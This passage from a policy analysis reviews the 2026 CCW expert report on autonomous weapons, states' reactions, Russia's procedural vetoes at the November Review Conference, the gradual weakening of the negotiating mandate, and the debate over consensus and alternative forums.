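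Mexico wanted stronger provisions on traceability, testing and bias, and a clearer definition of human judgment and control. Cuba went further and regretted that the text did not reflect the two-tier approach, though France and Spain thought it did. The disagreement is understandable because the report still contains prohibitions, but fewer and weaker ones than the drafts did. Mexico and Cuba still considered the report a sufficient basis for further work.

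Germany had also wanted more, but a few days later it called the report an excellent result, given how many ways there had been to derail the process. The United Kingdom considered it a significant milestone. The United States singled out the characterization and the paragraphs on control and human judgment as real advances. Russia welcomed the report but said in the same statement that its position had not changed. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. The report cannot have required very much of Russia if Russia could accept it without changing its position.

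The ICRC praised the chair's work in creating the conditions for consensus as outstanding. But it called the report a "missed opportunity" because it mostly restates general principles and does not give developers and soldiers the specific guidance they need. This criticizes the result, and only indirectly in den Bosch, whose drafts had contained more of that guidance, as the ICRC had acknowledged in August.

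Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" and said that states including Russia and the United States had weakened it by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Stop Killer Robots' director made a similar accusation to AFP. Both accusations are consistent with Thursday's open session, where the two governments asked for more changes while others asked for none. But much of the final bargaining took place in private, so the public record does not show which government demanded each deletion.

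Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for a treaty. The deletions do not seem to have driven supporters away, since Human Rights Watch counted 76 states ready to negotiate. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, compared with the 66 parties that Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted before the session.

### His defence

In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result" when he presented them to the committee. He said that the outcome was no single delegation's preferred one and that every delegation felt it had made difficult concessions. He did not see this as a loss, or as a sign that the work was complete. He said the convention could now continue its work on autonomous weapons from a stronger position than ever before.

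This is a fair claim when compared with the group's past. Like the 2023 session, this one ended in late-night deletions, but this time delegates kept a characterization and a set of substantive provisions. In den Bosch had said in March what outcome he would see as a failure, and he clearly did better than that.

The word "monumental" is harder to defend when the report is compared with in den Bosch's own June text. The report recommends that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus on the group's future work, but it does not recommend negotiations. Many of its provisions restate existing law, and it omits several from the June text that would have set out how armies should apply that law.

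His point about concessions is true, but it makes them sound more equal than they were. At the committee, the governments that regretted missing provisions were mostly those that wanted stronger rules, among them Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland. Russia, India and Israel voiced no comparable regrets about the text. The United States and its allies on this question did accept "control" and a broad characterization. But a government willing to end without a report could bargain harder than one that badly wanted a result. The states that had warned against further dilution on Thursday accepted it by Saturday morning.

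In den Bosch is directly responsible for removing paragraph 34 and for leaving the restriction to military objects out of his June text. He is harder to blame for the loss of the predictability provisions, which he had restored in June and defended on Thursday. He could have refused to remove them, but then any government opposed to them could have blocked the report.

His best-supported claim was that the work was unfinished, and nobody at the committee disagreed. The ICRC wanted states to settle the missing provisions in treaty negotiations, while the United States wanted experts to have more time to discuss some of the same subjects.

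## Vetoes and the missed 2026 deadline

The GGE's report left the Seventh Review Conference to decide, by consensus, what the group should do next. At the Preparatory Committee in September, governments disagreed mainly over whether the next mandate should be to negotiate.

Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico said it should. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria argued that another round of deliberation would not solve any questions left from the last session, and Brazil called a simple extension "not an acceptable outcome". Panama doubted that more talks were worth their cost and suggested that, under a mandate like the old one, the group should meet for five days at most. The ICRC's delegate called the old mandate "finished, concluded, finalised and done".

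The United States wanted several more years of talks, with more sessions each year, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges on how states apply existing law to these weapons. India asked for enough time to keep deliberating and suggested that states compare how they were carrying out the agreed elements at home. Russia also wanted a new mandate, but for a group that "should remain a forum for discussions".

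Singapore made the best case for waiting. Its delegate accepted that many saw a binding treaty as the gold standard, but said that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using these weapons stayed out. This is a serious objection to a quick treaty but a weaker argument for more talks, because more than ten years of them had not changed Russia's position.

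Some of the treaty's supporters were already open to something weaker. France was open to negotiations but would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Switzerland would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments. These positions were realistic, but they also showed the treaty's opponents, two months in advance, that some supporters would compromise.

### Russia and the agenda

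Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reported that two annual CCW meetings on 12 and 13 November, before the conference opened, ended without adopting their agendas. Russia would agree to the agendas only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day, in "a non-politicised manner", and the whole slot stopped if any party complained. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

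Russia aimed the conditions at the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. Ireland said the conditions would amount to "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany argued that the conditions would take power from the conference president, and the United States also objected.

On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Stanciuc, citing Politico, wrote that delegates kept talking informally to get around the veto. Russia also kept out the EU and other observers.

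The exclusions led to a row on the last day. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the Guardian reported that the Egyptian delegation shouted at the conference chair because several countries outside the convention could not take part. The chair was Julian Thöni, Switzerland's disarmament ambassador. If the exclusions followed from Russia's objections, as Politico's account suggests, he was not responsible for them.

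### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The first proposals differed widely. The United States suggested five years of work on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within one year.

Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch dismissed the American timetable and told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. She had worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, but states negotiated both outside the CCW. Her experience is therefore better evidence that a fast process can work elsewhere than that the CCW can meet a one-year deadline under its consensus rule.

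A third proposal, to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, had the most support. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed it early in the week, while about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots gave its mid-conference count in the title of *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they made up about three quarters of its members.

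The majority's proposal then lost ground in stages, which Løvold followed from draft to draft.

| Time | What states would do | Would the result be binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | Yes |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, an instrument or several instruments | Disputed |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Unclear, as few delegates knew what the term meant |
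| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements | In part |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Left open |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Left open |

On Friday Russia repeatedly raised objections and proposed minor amendments, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters story. Delegates told each other that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The treaty's supporters feared ending with no agreement. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," said Frederico Meyer, Brazil's disarmament ambassador. Negotiators announced a deal at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday.

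At the last step, Russia alone blocked agreement. By two o'clock the text no longer promised a treaty, and the objections that Løvold reports to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions" came from Russia. But EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Without Russia, the conference might have agreed to negotiate something, but probably not a treaty.

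Diplomats also told the Guardian that the Americans were looking for a path to consensus while Russia was filibustering. Løvold blames both countries, because both had worked to weaken the text earlier in the week. Reporters also disagreed about France and Germany. NPR counted them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while the Guardian counted them among those that resisted. Politico's more detailed account may explain the difference. It reported that France wanted a "hybrid document" and Germany an "international instrument" that was not necessarily a protocol. The Guardian listed China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, so the major military powers were not united against it.

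### What the new mandate is worth

A group of governmental experts will now work on the instrument and report in 2028. Guterres and the ICRC's president had wanted a finished treaty by 2026.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". That is a little unfair. The 2023 mandate was for elements of an instrument, and the new one is for the instrument itself, in two years instead of the five that the United States had proposed. But states have again put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding, a question that in den Bosch's mandate had also left open. In 2028, any party can block an answer it dislikes.

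Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC said it regretted the outcome. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had warned four days before the conference that failing to act decisively would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said the decision meant "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

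Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Her office has to work with all 128 parties, so she could hardly have called it a failure. She also urged states to start work on regulation immediately, according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

The activists quoted in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, accused Russia, the United States and other military powers of blocking stronger language. In another statement, Tegmark blamed the consensus principle for "an empty agreement".

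### The argument over consensus

Critics mainly argue that consensus no longer works as its defenders describe. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that it has "gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". When every decision requires unanimity, the state that cares least about a result can demand the most for its agreement. Many other international bodies can settle disputes by majority vote, at least on procedure, but the CCW cannot.

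Press reports have also criticised the convention's record. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that the CCW had passed no new laws regulating weapons in the past 30 years. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the parties adopted a binding protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003. The claim is close to the truth if it refers only to restrictions on using weapons, since the 2003 protocol deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions after the fighting and does not ban any weapon. The parties agreed their last new ban, on blinding lasers, in 1995 and tightened the rules on mines in 1996, which may explain the figure of 30 years.

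The 2003 protocol is also evidence that the consensus rule does not make new law impossible, because the parties agreed on it by consensus. In September Norway cited the negotiating mandates behind it as a model for autonomous weapons, since they had combined negotiations with meetings of experts. But rules on autonomous weapons could threaten countries' weapons programmes, which clearing up old shells did not. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, a month before the conference.

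Defenders of consensus say it keeps the states that build these weapons in the talks. South Korea said in September that the involvement of all major states would keep the work practical and effective, and India valued the CCW for bringing the major military powers together with a wider membership. The GGE's report is good evidence for their view, because the United States and Russia both accepted it and would probably have ignored a text adopted over their objections.

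The November conference is better evidence for the critics. Russia kept taking part, but it used the consensus rule to exclude other participants and delay the agenda. Its participation did not produce a commitment either. Consensus seems to have worked fairly well for describing the problem but badly for agreeing to act on it. The parties could vote on agendas and speaking rights and keep consensus for adopting a protocol, but under current practice that change would itself require consensus.

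### Negotiating somewhere else

The idea of leaving the CCW is older than in den Bosch's chairmanship. Amnesty International UK reported after the failed Review Conference of 2021 that campaigners thought a separate process might be necessary. By November 2026 the suggestion was common. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. After the conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) concluded in a headline, "We must take the issue elsewhere".

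The two main routes are separate negotiations among willing states, as happened with mines, and the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes the Assembly as more flexible than the CCW. The Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 passed with 152 votes in favour, four against and 11 abstentions, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026). Voting for a resolution is easier than joining a treaty, however, and some of those 152 governments would presumably not join one.

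Panama had pointed out in September that states could stay inside the convention by holding a special conference, which a majority can demand under Article 8. Since 98 states favour a binding instrument, that majority probably exists, but Russia could object to the special conference's agenda as well.

South Africa opposed moving the talks to another forum, although it wanted a clear negotiating mandate. It told the Preparatory Committee that the strength of multilateralism was bringing together states with different security interests and technical abilities. It warned that spreading the discussion over several forums could deepen divisions just when states needed more coherence. Russia and India also opposed parallel talks, but their position was consistent with wanting to avoid new restrictions or allow more time. South Africa's warning carries more weight because its government wanted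 negotiations.

Its case depended on the CCW being able to negotiate, which was still a reasonable hope in September. Brazil accepted that month that the CCW was the best path, but added that the goal "cannot be indefinitely postponed". After November, a government that shares South Africa's concern has to weigh a treaty without Russia and the United States against two more years of talks in which either country can block a treaty.

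The landmine ban suggests that the first option has some value, because a treaty can influence states that stay outside it. The United States never ratified the ban, but over time it stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpiles, as NPR noted. It is uncertain whether a treaty would have the same effect on autonomous weapons, because armies expect to rely on them more in future.

### In den Bosch's part

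In den Bosch had no formal authority over any of this because his chairmanship had ended with the GGE's mandate. Thöni presided over the Review Conference, and Peru's ambassador chaired the committee responsible for autonomous weapons. In den Bosch had told the Preparatory Committee that the GGE's recommendations placed the next step "in the hands of the High Contracting Parties". He had also promised his support as outgoing chair and "in my national capacity", so he could still give advice and speak for the Netherlands. But he could not put forward the president's drafts or decide when to stop bargaining.

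The Netherlands was not one of the seven countries behind the one-year proposal. The Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, the Associated Press coverage and Løvold's account of the final night do not quote In den Bosch or the Dutch delegation.

He could affect the report that the conference started from, but Russia could have blocked any stronger recommendation in it, just as it blocked negotiations in November. His optimism is easier to criticise. He had presented the report as evidence of the "continuing value" of the CCW, but governments could agree on its contents partly because they did not have to decide whether those contents would ever be binding. When that question came up ten weeks later, they did not agree.

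His earlier decision not to contest Russia's condition about non-governmental groups on 31 August looks better after the dispute in November. The EU's members rightly resisted a harsher demand that month, which would have let any single party silence every observer, but the dispute disrupted the conference from its first day.
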